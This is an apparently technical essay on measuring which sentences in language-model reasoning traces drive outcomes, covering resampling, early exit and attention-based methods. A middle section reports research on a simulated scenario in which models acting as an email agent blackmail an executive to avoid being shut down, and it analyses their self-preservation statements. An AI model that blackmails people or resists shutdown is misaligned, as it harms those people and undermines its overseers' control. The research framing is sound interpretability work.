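Forced answers and counterfactual importance rank calculations differently because they register a sentence's effect at different times. Counterfactual importance is high when the model chooses a method, because that choice changes its likely final answer. Forced answers shift later, when the model works through the method and writes the answer down, though most continuations would have reached that answer anyway. Neither ranking is wrong, but only the counterfactual one indicates what would have happened if the model had written something else.

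A calculation can be necessary even when the sentence containing it has low counterfactual importance, because a model that skips the calculation in that sentence can do it in the next. *Thought Branches* (2025) points out that counterfactual importance doesn't account for removed content that reappears later in the trace.

The type of replacement also complicates comparisons between sentence types. Bogdan and colleagues found that the model usually replaced computations and uncertainty sentences with others of the same type, but more often replaced planning sentences with other types. The score for a planning sentence may therefore partly measure the effect of planning rather than not planning at that point, while the score for a computation mostly measures the effect of doing that computation rather than another.

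Position in the trace may also explain some of the ranking. Problem-setup sentences rank fairly high even though they mostly repeat the question. They come near the start, when the outcome is most open to change, while final answers come when it is almost settled. Comparing planning and computation sentences at similar success probabilities would separate the effect of a sentence's function from that of its position.

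Bogdan and colleagues warn that estimates are unreliable when fewer than about ten replacements pass the filter. With ten rollouts and a true success probability of 50 percent, the standard error is 16 percentage points. Noise also inflates estimates of KL divergence, because two samples from the same distribution almost never match exactly. If five answers are equally likely and the sentence has no effect, the average estimate is about 0.04 nats with 100 rollouts on each side, but about 0.2 nats if only ten replacements pass the filter.

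This upward bias probably doesn't explain why plans rank above calculations. Calculations tend to have fewer different replacements, so noise should inflate their scores more. But the bias could put individual sentences at the top of a ranking by chance, especially calculations with few usable rollouts.

The small number of problems limits the result more. The 20 traces contain roughly 450 planning sentences, but these come from only ten problems, and sentences from one trace share most of their preceding text. A few problems where the answer depends heavily on the choice of method could raise the average for all planning sentences. A second distilled model showed the same ranking, but it was tested on the same ten problems.

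### How many bits the hexadecimal number 66666 needs

The hexadecimal trace is one case where the choice of method is decisive. The model's first answer, 20 bits, allows four bits for each of the five digits. But the first 6 is 0110 in binary, and its leading zero doesn't count, so the correct answer is 3 + 4 × 4 = 19.

The model gets 20 in sentence 8. Sentence 9 is a question about whether this is always right, and the answer in sentence 10 is that it probably is. Sentence 12 is a proposal to check the result by converting the number or looking for a leading zero. But the success probability falls steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12.

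It then rises sharply at sentence 13, where the model proposes converting the number to decimal. Sentence 13 has the highest counterfactual importance in the trace. Bogdan and colleagues list five alternatives that the model wrote at this point:

| What the replacement does | Final answer in that rollout |
|---|---|
| Notes that the first digit, 6, is 0110 in binary | Wrong |
| Proposes converting the number to decimal first | Right |
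| Proposes converting the first few digits to binary | Wrong |
| Proposes thinking about the conversion process | Wrong |
| Proposes converting the number step by step | Right |

The first alternative states the fact that resolves the problem, but its rollout still ended with a wrong answer. The second restates the original sentence's plan in different words. If the filter counted it as different, sentence 13 would look less important than it is. The list shows only one rollout for each replacement, which isn't enough to judge how well any of the five works in general.

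After sentence 13, the original trace calculates

6 × 65,536 + 6 × 4,096 + 6 × 256 + 6 × 16 + 6 = 419,430

The number lies between 2¹⁸ (262,144) and 2¹⁹ (524,288), so it needs 19 bits, which is the answer the model reaches in sentence 41. Forcing an answer right after sentence 13 does not reveal the turning point, because the only answer in the text so far is 20.

Sentence 13 makes the right answer much more likely but not certain. The model finds that 19 conflicts with its earlier answer, repeats the conversion and gets 419,430 again. In sentence 66 it suggests that leading zeros don't count, but in sentence 72 it considers whether the number has exactly 20 bits after all. The rollouts don't all reach the right answer until after sentence 73.

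The case is a good illustration of why a plan can matter more than the calculations that follow. It is weaker evidence of how common this is, because the decimal method happens to avoid the leading-zero mistake. If both methods had led to the same answer, choosing between them would have had little effect, even if the sentence clearly stated a plan.

### How one sentence affects a later one

Bogdan and colleagues use the same rollouts to measure whether one sentence makes a later one more likely. For sentences S_i and S_j, the measure is

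E(i → j) = P( S_j appears, given S_i ) − P( S_j appears, given T_i ≉ S_i )

To calculate the effect, they search every rollout for the sentence most similar to S_j and count a match if the similarity is at least 0.8. If 60 percent of rollouts contain a match when S_i is present and 20 percent do when the model replaces S_i, the effect is +0.40. A negative value means that S_i makes the later sentence less likely.

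Unlike the formula, the published pseudocode compares rollouts that keep S_i with all rollouts that replace it, including those whose replacement has the same meaning. If the actual code works this way, it will give smaller effects than the formula for sentences with many similar replacements.

In one trace, the problem is to find how many more 4s than 8s a printer needs to number the pages of a book from 1 to 488. Sentence 12 is a plan to count the 4s in the units place. It raises the chance of sentence 16, a smaller plan that reads "Starting with the 4's", by 0.39.

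Later, in sentence 63, the model subtracts 98 from 187 and gets 89. This raises the chance of sentence 64 by 0.24. In sentence 64, the model writes that the difference seems large, which raises the chance that it goes through each step again by 0.32, and the chance of each of four later checks by about 0.25. Some effects are negative. Sentence 39, which adds up the 4s in all three places, lowers the chance of a later check of the hundreds place by 0.22.

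The model was right to doubt 89, but the correct answer is 90, so 89 is too small rather than too large. The trace counts 48 fours in the units place, but there are 49 (in 4, 14, 24 and so on up to 484). Its other counts are correct, including the count for the hundreds place, which one of the later checks covers.

The similarity rule is poorly suited to finding this mistake. It would probably treat a sentence with 49 fours as having the same meaning as one with 48, and a total of 188 as matching a total of 187. The measure can show that doubt led to more checking, but it may not show which calculation made the answer wrong.

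Some of the smaller effects could be noise. With 100 rollouts on each side, the standard error of a difference can be as high as 0.07. An effect of 0.39 is far larger than that, but the paper also lists effects of 0.06 and 0.10. A trace of about 90 sentences has about 4,000 pairs of sentences, and Bogdan and colleagues display the 32 sentences with the largest total effects. A few of the displayed links are therefore likely to be due to chance.

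Rollout length also matters because a match can occur anywhere in the continuation. A sentence that makes the model write more gives every later sentence more chances to appear. Sentence 64 may raise the chance of so many checks partly because its expression of doubt prolongs the trace.

The measure also combines direct and indirect effects. Sentence 63 makes sentence 65 more likely, but perhaps only by prompting the doubt in sentence 64. Bogdan and colleagues developed a separate method, attention suppression, to isolate direct effects.

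### How the method compares with token resampling

In a forum discussion of the paper, Bogdan and colleagues describe their approach as quite similar to that of *Forking Paths*, which resampled GPT-3.5's responses token by token. They say theirs differs in that it focuses on reasoning models and uses sentences, which allows comparisons between functions such as planning and checking.

Reasoning models write far more than models that are only told to think step by step. On difficult questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, a distilled version of Llama-3.3-70B wrote about ten times as many sentences as the original model. According to the reply in the discussion, reasoning models may be more likely to go back and correct a mistake, which would change which steps affect the answer. According to the same reply, they may also organise their traces more around plans, but there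 is no evidence for this yet.

Numbers and operators made up more than half of Lin and colleagues' critical tokens on MATH, whereas calculations rank low in the sentence study. Error correction could help explain this difference. One wrong digit can make the answer to a short solution wrong, but in a long trace the model may catch it, as it could have done when it repeated the hexadecimal conversion. Reasoning models don't always catch such errors, though, and the miscount in the page-numbering trace survived several rounds of checking. The similarity filter may also hide wrong digits that do affect the answer.

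To test these explanations, researchers could resample the same traces by token and by sentence, and compare numbers by value instead of by embedding. *Does the Model Know Which Steps Matter?* notes that even sentence-level resampling takes hundreds of rollouts per prompt, and proposes small classifiers that predict a sentence's importance from the model's internal activations. These could greatly reduce the compute needed, but a classifier trained on counterfactual importance would also learn any errors that the filter introduces.

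## Steps that reappear after removal and answers settled early

A sentence's measured effect can mislead in two ways. The model may restate the removed idea a few sentences later, so the rollouts don't show what happens without it. The answer may also be settled already, so even a sentence that reads like a turning point doesn't change it.

### Removing an idea until it stays away

Counterfactual importance requires only that the sentence directly replacing the original has a different meaning, so the original idea can still appear later in the rollout. In the previous section's example, a plan leads to the right answer 80 percent of the time and other plans do so 20 percent of the time. If the model returns to the original plan in 90 percent of the rollouts that begin with something else, the plan's measured importance drops from 0.83 to about 0.01 nats.

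*Thought Branches* measures how stubbornly an idea returns. Its resilience score counts how many times researchers must intervene before the content of a removed sentence stays out of the trace:

1. Cut the trace just before the sentence and let the model write a new continuation.
2. Find the sentence in the continuation that is most similar to the original.
3. If the similarity is above a threshold (the median in the data), add one to the score, cut just before that sentence and let the model continue again.
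4. Stop when no sentence is similar enough, or after a set number of rounds.

If every continuation has the same chance q of containing the idea, the average score is q/(1 − q). An average score of 1 then means the idea comes back half the time, and 4 means it comes back 80 percent of the time.

The researchers use the final rollouts from this procedure for a stricter measure, which they call counterfactual++ importance:

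I⁺⁺_i = D( A′_i given T_j ≉ S_i for every j ≥ i ‖ A_i )

As before, A_i is the distribution of outcomes with sentence S_i and A′_i is the distribution without it. Now every later sentence T_j, not just the first, must differ in meaning from S_i.

### Self-preservation in a blackmail scenario

The team applied both measures to a simulated decision from Anthropic's 2025 research on agentic misalignment. The model plays Alex, an AI system that reads a company's email. Alex learns that Kyle, the chief technology officer, will wipe it at 5 pm, seven minutes after the session starts, and that Kyle is having an affair. Alex can accept the wipe, argue against it, report Kyle or blackmail him, among other options.

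The study covered four open models: two Qwen models, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Ultra and DeepSeek-R1. For each model, it used 20 traces that ended in blackmail and ran 100 rollouts per sentence. GPT-4.1-mini sorted the outcomes and labelled the sentences by function, such as assessing the situation, identifying leverage over Kyle, planning or expressing a wish to survive.

Plain counterfactual importance was roughly the same for every type of sentence. On the stricter measure, planning sentences, such as a proposal to threaten Kyle with exposure, scored higher than the rest. Self-preservation sentences, such as "My primary goal is survival", scored only about 0.001 to 0.003 nats. They also had the lowest resilience in all four models, at about 1 to 4 rounds, and inserting more of them barely changed the blackmail rate. *Thought Branches* concludes that these statements are probably rationalisations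 and do not drive the decision.

If the model blackmails Kyle half the time, those scores of 0.001 to 0.003 nats correspond to a change of about two to four percentage points in that rate. With 100 rollouts on each side and two common outcomes, chance alone would produce a higher average, about 0.01 nats. The low scores therefore suggest that nearly all these rollouts ended the same way, or that the team pooled or smoothed its estimates. The scores are consistent with no effect, but if the outcome was almost certain, a modest influence would have been hard to detect.

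The high score for plans is partly a product of the stricter measure. Suppose removing a plan to blackmail Kyle has no effect, and 50 of 100 rollouts still end in blackmail. Suppose also that the model restates the plan in 45 of those 50 and in none of the others. Keeping only the rollouts without the plan leaves 55, of which 5 end in blackmail. The rate appears to fall from 50 to 9 percent, a divergence of 0.39 nats. Repeated resampling reduces this problem because it replaces each recurrence instead of discarding the whole rollout. But a model can hardly blackmail someone without writing something that resembles a plan, though it can easily do so without mentioning its survival.

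The experiment also tests only the effect of *stating* a motive. The prompt instructs the model to consider what the situation means for its ability to keep pursuing its goals, and that instruction remains after a self-preservation sentence is removed, so the model could act on the motive without repeating it. The researchers call this a null finding and say it isn't definitive evidence about whether current models try to preserve themselves.

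These results don't show how the stricter measure would rank sentences in mathematics, because the paper's mathematics appendix covers only insertions. Calculations might well rank higher. In the hexadecimal problem, for example, a model that could never write 419,430, or anything close to it, would have to find another method.

### Inserting sentences the model would not have written

Researchers have often tested reasoning traces by inserting sentences they wrote themselves. *Thought Branches* calls such text *off-policy* if the model would not plausibly have produced it from the preceding context. Researchers can instead sample many next sentences from the model and keep the ones that express the desired meaning, which makes the insertion on-policy.

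The team compared four sources of sentences that might discourage blackmail or whistleblowing, for example by raising a doubt, an ethical concern or another option. Three of the sources were off-policy: handwritten sentences, sentences from another model's traces, and sentences from the same model's traces in a different context. These had little effect on how often the model went through with the act. Sentences from the fourth source, which was on-policy, had larger effects and eliminated the behaviour for some targets. The pattern was similar at random positions and at the five most important positions in each trace.

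A separate analysis covers the 128 characters on either side of each insertion. The table shows the percentage of insertions that the model ignored and the percentage after which it changed its approach. In the remaining cases, it acknowledged the new sentence but carried on as before.

| Source of sentence | Blackmail: ignored | Changed | Whistleblowing: ignored | Changed | Mathematics: ignored | Changed |
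|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another model | 26.1 | 64.2 | 25.7 | 70.5 | 24.2 | 49.9 |
| Handwritten | 24.5 | 64.7 | 14.0 | 78.5 | 9.2 | 64.7 |
| Same model, other context | 27.6 | 62.0 | 17.8 | 77.8 | 22.5 | 48.6 |
| On-policy | 11.4 | 67.4 | 7.1 | 87.4 | 32.3 | 55.1 |

In the blackmail scenario, the model ignored on-policy sentences less than half as often as the others, but they changed its approach only about three percentage points more often than handwritten ones. In mathematics, the model ignored on-policy sentences most often and handwritten ones least often. The researchers suggest that a correction to a calculation depends less on its context than a change of strategy does. But on-policy sentences still had the highest average effect in mathematics, at 3.84 on a scale from 0 to 5, compared with 3.49 to 3.59 for the others.

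*Thought Branches* attributes the weak effect of off-policy text to error correction, in which the model ignores or overwrites a sentence that doesn't fit. A model's next-token probabilities depend only on the text so far, so the same sentence in the same place has the same effect whatever its source. Any advantage of on-policy sentences must therefore come from their wording.

The published examples support this. After the model speculates that Kyle's mistress might have his passcode, an on-policy sentence calls the idea speculative, and the model considers writing to the board instead. The handwritten "Actually, I'm not sure about this" would fit almost anywhere, and in one case the model kept discussing Kyle's keycard after it. The team also had an AI agent write sentences with access to the model's log-probabilities, but these still had less effect than on-policy ones, so being likely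 is apparently not enough to make a sentence as effective. A fairer comparison would match the sentences for how specifically they address the preceding text.

An edit can also affect the rest of a trace without changing the final answer. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) reports that models can recover from inserted text and still answer correctly, but that random text often makes the rest of the trace more than 50 percent longer.

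### Hints that act a little at a time

Even if removed ideas never reappeared, a reasoning trace might have no decisive sentence. *Thought Branches* tests this with multiple-choice questions from MMLU and a hint that favours a wrong answer, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)." The model is R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, which Bogdan and colleagues also used for mathematics.

The researchers ran each question 100 times with the hint and 100 times without it. They kept 40 questions for which the hint raised the chance of the suggested answer by at least 10 percentage points. For each, they picked one trace that reached the suggested answer without mentioning the hint. They cut the trace after each sentence, placed the part before the cut after the same question without the hint, and sampled 100 completions. Any shift towards the hinted answer must come from the transplanted sentences, since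 the hint is no longer there.

The hinted answer usually became gradually more likely as the transplanted part got longer. The team's conference slides for *Thought Branches* describe this as having "no single pivot point". The model also wrote "Wait" 30 percent less often when it had a hint, which suggests the hint made it less likely to reconsider. The researchers call this nudged reasoning. On their account, the hint slightly biases many choices, such as which fact to recall or whether to go back, and these biases add up. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) likewise finds that the reasoning text carries part of a hint's effect even when it never mentions the hint.

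Part of the rise would occur without any hint. In any trace that concludes with B, the chance of B must be close to 100 percent by the last sentence, whatever made the model choose B. To isolate the hint's contribution, the team would need to compare these traces with unhinted traces that reached the same wrong answer. The difference in the use of "Wait" is better evidence that the hint changed the reasoning, because it comes from comparing runs with and without hints.

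Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026), in *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, repeated the transplant experiment with the same model and 40 traces that didn't mention the misleading cue. They acknowledge that their study also lacks this comparison. Half of the traces followed a fabricated medical claim, and half followed a bare assertion that a certain option was correct. The median trace reached a 50 percent chance of the wrong answer 35 percent of the way through with the fabricated claim and 72 percent of the way through with the bare assertion. Unstated influences therefore don't all build up at the same point in a trace. A false fact can affect the diagnosis from the start, while an assertion may matter mainly when the model weighs the options.

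Influence is also spread over many sentences in hiring decisions. *Thought Branches* had Qwen3-8B decide whether to interview a candidate for an IT job, using eight prompts for which its answers varied. The study changed the candidate's name to suggest a different gender and ethnicity, sampled 500 traces per version, and resampled each trace once from every sentence. It then grouped similar sentences and averaged their effects.

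Sentences such as "But the question is whether he should be interviewed" had the largest effect, raising the chance of an interview by 7.5 points. Most of the other listed effects were below three points. Some of these are probably noise, since "The candidate is John Smith" lowered the chance by 2.6 points for one résumé and raised it by 1.5 for another.

Small effects can still add up to a bias. Sentences that were more common for one group tended to have effects in the direction of the known difference in interview rates, though the correlation was modest (0.25). A separate statistical model attributed 77.5 percent of the difference between Black female and White male candidates to which sentences appeared. That estimate doesn't use resampling, so it shows an association and not how much changing the sentences would shrink the difference.

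### What gradual influence means for pivotal sentences

A measure based on KL divergence gives very little weight to gradual change. If one sentence raises the chance of an answer from 20 to 80 percent, its importance is 0.83 nats. If the same increase is spread evenly over 60 sentences, each scores about 0.0002 or 0.0003 nats, and together they score only 0.014. This happens because, for small changes, the divergence grows with the square of the shift, so splitting an effect into many parts greatly reduces the total. Sampling noise with 100 rollouts is also much larger than one percentage point.

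A list of a trace's most important sentences may therefore look complete even when most of the influence comes from sentences not on the list. Adding up the signed changes in the probability of one answer avoids this problem, because small changes then count in proportion to their size.

The hint results are compatible with the evidence for decisive steps in other traces, such as the choice of method in the hexadecimal problem or the few sharp changes in *Forking Fast*. A hint is different because it is present at every sentence and can affect all of them. How much the influence is concentrated in a few sentences seems to depend on the problem, and sometimes no sentence will be pivotal.

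### Forcing an answer after every sentence

A sentence may also look important in the text but come too late to matter. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, look for the point where the answer settles by using early exit, a form of the forced-answer method from the previous section. After each sentence, they take the model's most likely answer and record its confidence p_i, based on the probability of the answer's first token. The contribution of sentence i is

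Δ_i = p_i − p_(i−1)

They call the sentence with the largest increase the *commitment boundary*. They also classify each position as having no confident answer, a confident answer that later changes (a mid-guess), or the final answer.

They tested gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and Gemma-4-26B on mathematics problems (MATH-500 and AIME 2025), logic puzzles (ZebraLogic) and science questions (GPQA Diamond). In gpt-oss-20b's traces on MATH-500, confidence was mostly close to either its starting or final level. The largest increase was typically 4.6 times the second largest.

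Every trace has a largest increase, so finding a boundary doesn't by itself show that the answer appears abruptly. The ratio of 4.6 is better evidence that it often does. However, the team kept only traces in which the model got the answer wrong without reasoning and the full trace raised its confidence in the correct answer by at least 0.5. The results therefore apply to problems where reasoning clearly helped.

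The boundary came after 13 to 23 percent of the trace in many of Gemma's results, and after 43 to 68 percent in gpt-oss-20b's. Scalena and colleagues conclude that its position depends more on the model family than on the task. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) emphasise difficulty instead. Forced answers from DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B were highly accurate from the start of the trace on MMLU-Redux, where many questions require only recall, but began near chance and improved gradually on GPQA Diamond.

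These findings conflict less than they seem to. Scalena and colleagues dropped every trace whose question the model could have answered correctly without reasoning, which removed many of the easy questions on which Boppana and colleagues saw the earliest answers. The remaining questions vary less in difficulty, so differences between models will stand out more.

### What the model writes after the boundary

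*Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) reports that five models wrote 41 to 52 percent of their reasoning tokens after a trial answer first matched the final one. Scalena and colleagues describe the text after the boundary as epiphenomenal, meaning it accompanies the decision without affecting it.

To test this, they corrupted numbers in gpt-oss-20b's traces on AIME 2025 by adding or subtracting up to five, then forced the model to answer. In one condition, they kept only the text up to the boundary and corrupted numbers in that text. In the other, they kept the full trace and corrupted only numbers after the boundary. The table shows how often the model still gave its original answer.

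| Share of numbers corrupted | Before the boundary | After the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The design of the comparison favours the team's conclusion. If the corruption comes after the boundary, the model can still take its answer from the intact earlier calculation, but if it comes before, there is no later text that could correct the error. A fairer test would corrupt the early numbers but let the model continue. The later text also has some effect on the answer, since corrupting half its numbers changed the answer in 28 percent of runs.

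Words such as "wait" and "but" opened sentences about as often after the boundary as before it, so they are poor signs that the model might still change its answer. *ARBOR* (2026), which tracks failures in long traces, likewise finds that rechecking a step reverses the verdict in fewer than 5 percent of cases.

This doesn't contradict Bogdan and colleagues' finding that sentences expressing doubt have high counterfactual importance, because their analysis covers only doubts expressed while the outcome is still open. Boppana and colleagues also find that backtracking and sudden realisations occur mostly in responses where the model's internal confidence shifts considerably, though not always at the same sentence. A "wait" can be part of a real revision or just habitual wording.

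The text before the boundary shows clearer signs of deliberation. On MATH-500, gpt-oss-20b's traces with a mid-guess averaged 688 tokens, compared with 306 for those that went straight to the final answer. Separate traces for the same problem also tended to include the same mid-guesses. These wrong answers are apparently natural stopping points, such as intermediate results that look like the solution.

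Scalena and colleagues also trained small classifiers to detect the final answer from the model's internal activations, then stopped the reasoning at that point. On MATH-500, stopping gpt-oss-20b at the first positive signal kept 89 percent of its full accuracy and saved 39 percent of the tokens. Waiting for five positive signals in a row kept 98 percent and saved 26 percent. Much of the later text is unnecessary for the answer, but stopping as soon as the answer seems settled lowers accuracy.

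### Why early exit can miss a plan

The commitment boundary marks when a model can state its answer if interrupted, which may be long after the decisive choice. In the hexadecimal trace, early exit would probably place the boundary near sentence 41, where the model derives 19, and not detect the effect of the plan in sentence 13.

Wang and Zhu (2026), in *The Detection-Extraction Gap*, measured the size of this problem by comparing free continuations with forced answers from the same openings. They cut Qwen3-32B's traces on MATH-500 after the first 10 percent. For 70 percent of the problems, at least six of eight free continuations were correct, but the forced answer was correct for only 34 percent. One problem was to calculate 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 and so on up to −100. All eight continuations reached the correct answer, −50, but the forced answer was 50.

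Wang and Zhu interpret this as evidence that models know the answer before they can say it. A simpler explanation is that a continuation gives the model time to finish the calculation. A high success probability means that the model is likely to find the answer, even if it doesn't have it yet. Qwen3-32B solved 82 percent of these problems, so most continuations would have succeeded even from the beginning.

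The gap also complicates comparisons between model families. For GPT-OSS-120B, 92 percent of continuations from the 10 percent mark were correct, compared with 22 percent of forced answers. If forcing an answer lowers accuracy as much for the smaller gpt-oss-20b, its late boundary may partly reflect that drop.

Wang and Zhu report that agreement among Qwen3-32B's continuations then fell from 81 percent halfway through the trace to 68 percent near the end, and suggest that later reasoning can disturb a good answer. That can happen in individual traces, but it can't explain a fall in average success, because increases and decreases cancel out when continuations are sampled in the same way as the original trace (see the section on token resampling). A difference in sampling, such as a tighter length limit on the continuations, is a more likely cause.

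Scalena and colleagues prefer cutting a trace to editing it because the effect of an edit depends on how the model interprets the altered text. They don't specifically address plans whose effects come later, but they accept the underlying limitation that their results show only the answer the model would give if forced. They write that the phrase used to elicit an answer pushes the model to commit when it might have kept deliberating. They also note that taking only the most likely answer hides shifts among the alternatives, and they warn against treating everything after the boundary as useless.

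Running full rollouts from just before and just after each boundary would show which kind of turning point it is. If the success probability jumps there too, the sentence changed the outcome. If the probability was already high before the boundary, the sentence only stated a result the model was going to reach, and any decisive step came earlier.

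## Finding pivotal sentences from attention

Resampling a long trace takes thousands of rollouts, but one forward pass over the finished text gives every attention weight. If those weights reliably identified the pivotal sentences, researchers could skip most of the rollouts. Bogdan and colleagues looked for sentences that receive attention from much of the later text, and also blocked attention to one sentence at a time to see what changed.

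### From token weights to sentence scores

A 4,208-token trace has about 17 billion attention weights across the 1,920 heads of R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. Bogdan and colleagues condense each head's weights into a matrix with one row and one column per sentence. Each entry is the average weight from the later sentence's tokens to the earlier sentence's tokens. Suppose each sentence has two tokens. If the later sentence's first token has weights of 0.30 and 0.10 on the earlier sentence's tokens, and its second has weights of 0.24 and 0.16, the entry is 0.20.

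A sentence's score for that head is the average of its column, counting only sentences at least four later. This leaves out the nearest text, which tends to get more attention whatever it contains. Here is an invented matrix for one head and a trace of eight two-token sentences:

| Attention from | To sentence 1 | To sentence 2 | To sentence 3 | To sentence 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence 5 | 0.02 | – | – | – |
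| Sentence 6 | 0.02 | 0.20 | – | – |
| Sentence 7 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.02 | – |
| Sentence 8 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| **Score** | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Sentences 5 to 8 have no score because the trace ends too soon after them. To measure how sharply a head singles out a few sentences, Bogdan and colleagues compute the kurtosis of its scores, a statistic that is high when a few values lie far from the rest. For n scores v_i with mean v̄, it is

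K = [ (1/n) · Σ_i (v_i − v̄)⁴ ] / [ (1/n) · Σ_i (v_i − v̄)² ]²

The mean score in the example is 0.065. Sentence 2's score is 0.135 above the mean and the others are 0.045 below it, so K is 2.33, the highest possible value for four scores. A trace with 100 scores, all equal except for one spike, would have a K of 98, while scores that follow a bell curve have a K of about 3.

The team averages each head's kurtosis over the 20 traces and calls the heads with the highest averages receiver heads. It uses the top 16 to compare sentence types, the top 32 for the hexadecimal trace and the top 64 for correlations with resampling.

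Kurtosis depends on the shape of the score distribution, not on how large the scores are, so dividing every number in the example by 100 would leave it at 2.33. A head that puts nearly all its weight on the last few words can therefore count as a receiver head if its small remaining weight on distant text is concentrated on a few sentences.

### What receiver heads attend to

Bogdan and colleagues computed each head's kurtosis separately on two halves of the problems. The two sets of values correlated at 0.67, so concentrating on a few sentences is a fairly stable property of a head. The top 16 heads also tended to attend to the same sentences, with an average correlation of 0.60 between their scores. But randomly selected heads had a correlation of 0.45, so much of this agreement isn't specific to receiver heads.

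Receiver heads attended most to planning, uncertainty-management and self-checking sentences, and very little to active computation. In the hexadecimal trace, they attended more to sentences that start a calculation or state a key conclusion. Bogdan and colleagues use these sentences to divide the trace into chunks, such as setting up the conversion formula (sentences 13 to 19), calculating the decimal value (20 to 33) and working out the number of bits (34 to 41).

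The prominence of planning and doubt matches the resampling results, but self-checking sentences receive a lot of attention despite their low counterfactual importance. We would expect this if attention reflects how later text uses a sentence, whether or not the sentence changes the answer. "Wait, let me check my calculations again" starts a passage of checking, and much of that passage may attend back to it, but the answer stays the same if the calculation was right. Self-checks also tend to come in the second half of a trace, when the answer is less likely to change.

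Late in the page-numbering trace, a proposal in sentence 83 to recheck the 4s in the hundreds place raised the chance of a later checking sentence by 0.43, but the trace still ended with the wrong answer.

A sentence's position also affects its score. Suppose a trace has 144 sentences of equal length, and a head spreads its attention evenly over everything written so far. Sentence 10 then gets an average of 1.8 percent of the attention of the later sentences that count towards its score, while sentence 100 gets 0.8 percent. The difference arises because later sentences divide their attention among more predecessors.

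Bogdan and colleagues describe this dilution and an opposite effect. Heads generally attend more to recent text, which favors sentences near the end of a trace because they are close to everything that follows them. The team sees no reason to expect the two effects to cancel out. In exploratory checks, they found no sign that position invalidates the findings, but their only adjustment for it in the published scores was to leave out the nearest sentences. Comparing each sentence with others at a similar position would be a stricter test, especially for self-checks, which could receive some of their attention because they are close to the later text.

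Position might also explain why even random heads agree, since it affects every head's scores.

### Blocking attention to one sentence

Attention weights are weak evidence of influence. A head multiplies each weight by a vector computed from the earlier token, so a large weight on a near-zero vector contributes almost nothing. Even when the contribution is large, other parts of the model may not use it or may get the same information elsewhere.

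*Attention suppression* tests a sentence's influence by running the model on the same finished trace twice, the second time with a mask that stops all later tokens from attending to that sentence in any head or layer. At each later position, Bogdan and colleagues compute the KL divergence between the two runs' next-token probabilities. They then average the logarithms of these divergences over the tokens in each later sentence.

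Averaging logarithms can hide a large change at a single token. Suppose the mask produces a divergence of 1 nat at one digit and 0.0001 nats at each of the other nine tokens in a sentence. The average is about 0.00025 nats when converted back from logarithms. A sentence in which all ten tokens have a divergence of 0.001 nats would score about four times as high, even though none of its tokens depends much on the blocked sentence.

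The text stays fixed, so one sentence can't affect another by changing what the model writes in between. The measure still includes some indirect effects, though, because blocking attention to a sentence also changes the model's activations on the sentences in between, and those activations feed into later tokens.

In the hexadecimal trace, two of the strongest links start at sentence 12, which proposes checking the answer of 20 bits. One leads to sentence 43, which gives the new answer of 19 bits, and the other to sentence 66, which suggests that leading zeros don't count. Another link runs from sentence 43 to sentence 65, which raises the question of why the answers differ. Bogdan and colleagues interpret these links as a possible circuit for self-correction, in which a conflict between two conclusions leads the model to resolve it.

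That interpretation is plausible, but it comes from a few peaks among about 2,700 sentence pairs in one trace. Sentence 12 also mentions a leading zero, so its link to sentence 66 could partly reflect a repeated phrase.

Sentence 13, which has the highest counterfactual importance in the trace, isn't part of any of these links. Suppression is poorly suited to detecting its influence because a plan mainly affects what the model writes next, and suppression leaves that text in place. Once the trace contains the conversion to decimal, later sentences can use the result without attending to the proposal that led to it. Repetition can also hide a dependence. Sentence 33 restates the value 419,430 from sentence 32, so the number remains available when the mask blocks sentence 32.

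The mask also creates an input unlike anything in the model's training, as Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge. Some of the measured change may come from the unusual gap in the text rather than the loss of the sentence's content. They therefore compare the results with those from resampling, which doesn't have this problem.

### How far attention agrees with resampling

The table shows rank correlations averaged over the 20 traces. A rank correlation compares the order of two lists and ignores the size of the gaps between values.

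| Measures compared | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Suppression and resampling, all pairs of sentences | 0.20 | 0.12–0.27 |
| Suppression and resampling, pairs fewer than five sentences apart | 0.34 | 0.27–0.40 |
| Receiver-head score and effect on later sentences by resampling | 0.22 | 0.17–0.30 |
| Receiver-head score and effect on later sentences by suppression | 0.19 | 0.10–0.28 |

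The correlation for all pairs was positive in 19 of the 20 traces, and the correlation between receiver-head scores and resampling was positive in 18. These relationships are therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but they are too weak for attention to replace rollouts. If the two rankings follow a standard bell-curve relationship, a correlation of 0.22 means that about 30 percent of the sentences in the top fifth by resampling are also in the top fifth by receiver-head score, compared with 20 percent by chance. A team that ran rollouts only on the top fifth by receiver-head score would then miss about 70 percent of the top fifth by resampling.

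Bogdan and colleagues consider the agreement between suppression and resampling substantial, given that the two methods measure partly different things and resampling is noisy. Noise lowers a correlation, especially when most pairs of sentences have little effect on each other, as is probably the case here. To estimate how much noise lowers this correlation, the team could split the rollouts in half and measure how well the two halves agree.

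The distance between sentences could have raised the correlation instead. If both measures show stronger effects between nearby sentences, the two matrices will agree somewhat even if neither identifies specific links. But the correlation is higher among close pairs, where distance varies much less, which is some evidence that distance isn't the whole explanation.

These comparisons concern a sentence's effect on *later sentences*, not on the final answer. They therefore support using receiver-head scores, which take little compute, as a rough indicator of which sentences shape the text. Such sentences may have little effect on the answer, as self-checking shows.

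### Removing the heads

If receiver heads have a special role in reasoning, removing them should harm performance more than removing other heads. Bogdan and colleagues tested this on 32 MATH problems that the intact model solved between 10 and 90 percent of the time, with 16 responses per problem. Because receiver heads are more common in late layers, the control condition switched off another head from the same layer for each receiver head removed. The intact model scored 64.1 percent.

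| Heads removed | Accuracy without receiver heads | Accuracy without control heads |
|---|---|---|
| 256 (13%) | 48.8% | 52.7% |
| 512 (27%) | 27.7% | 37.3% |

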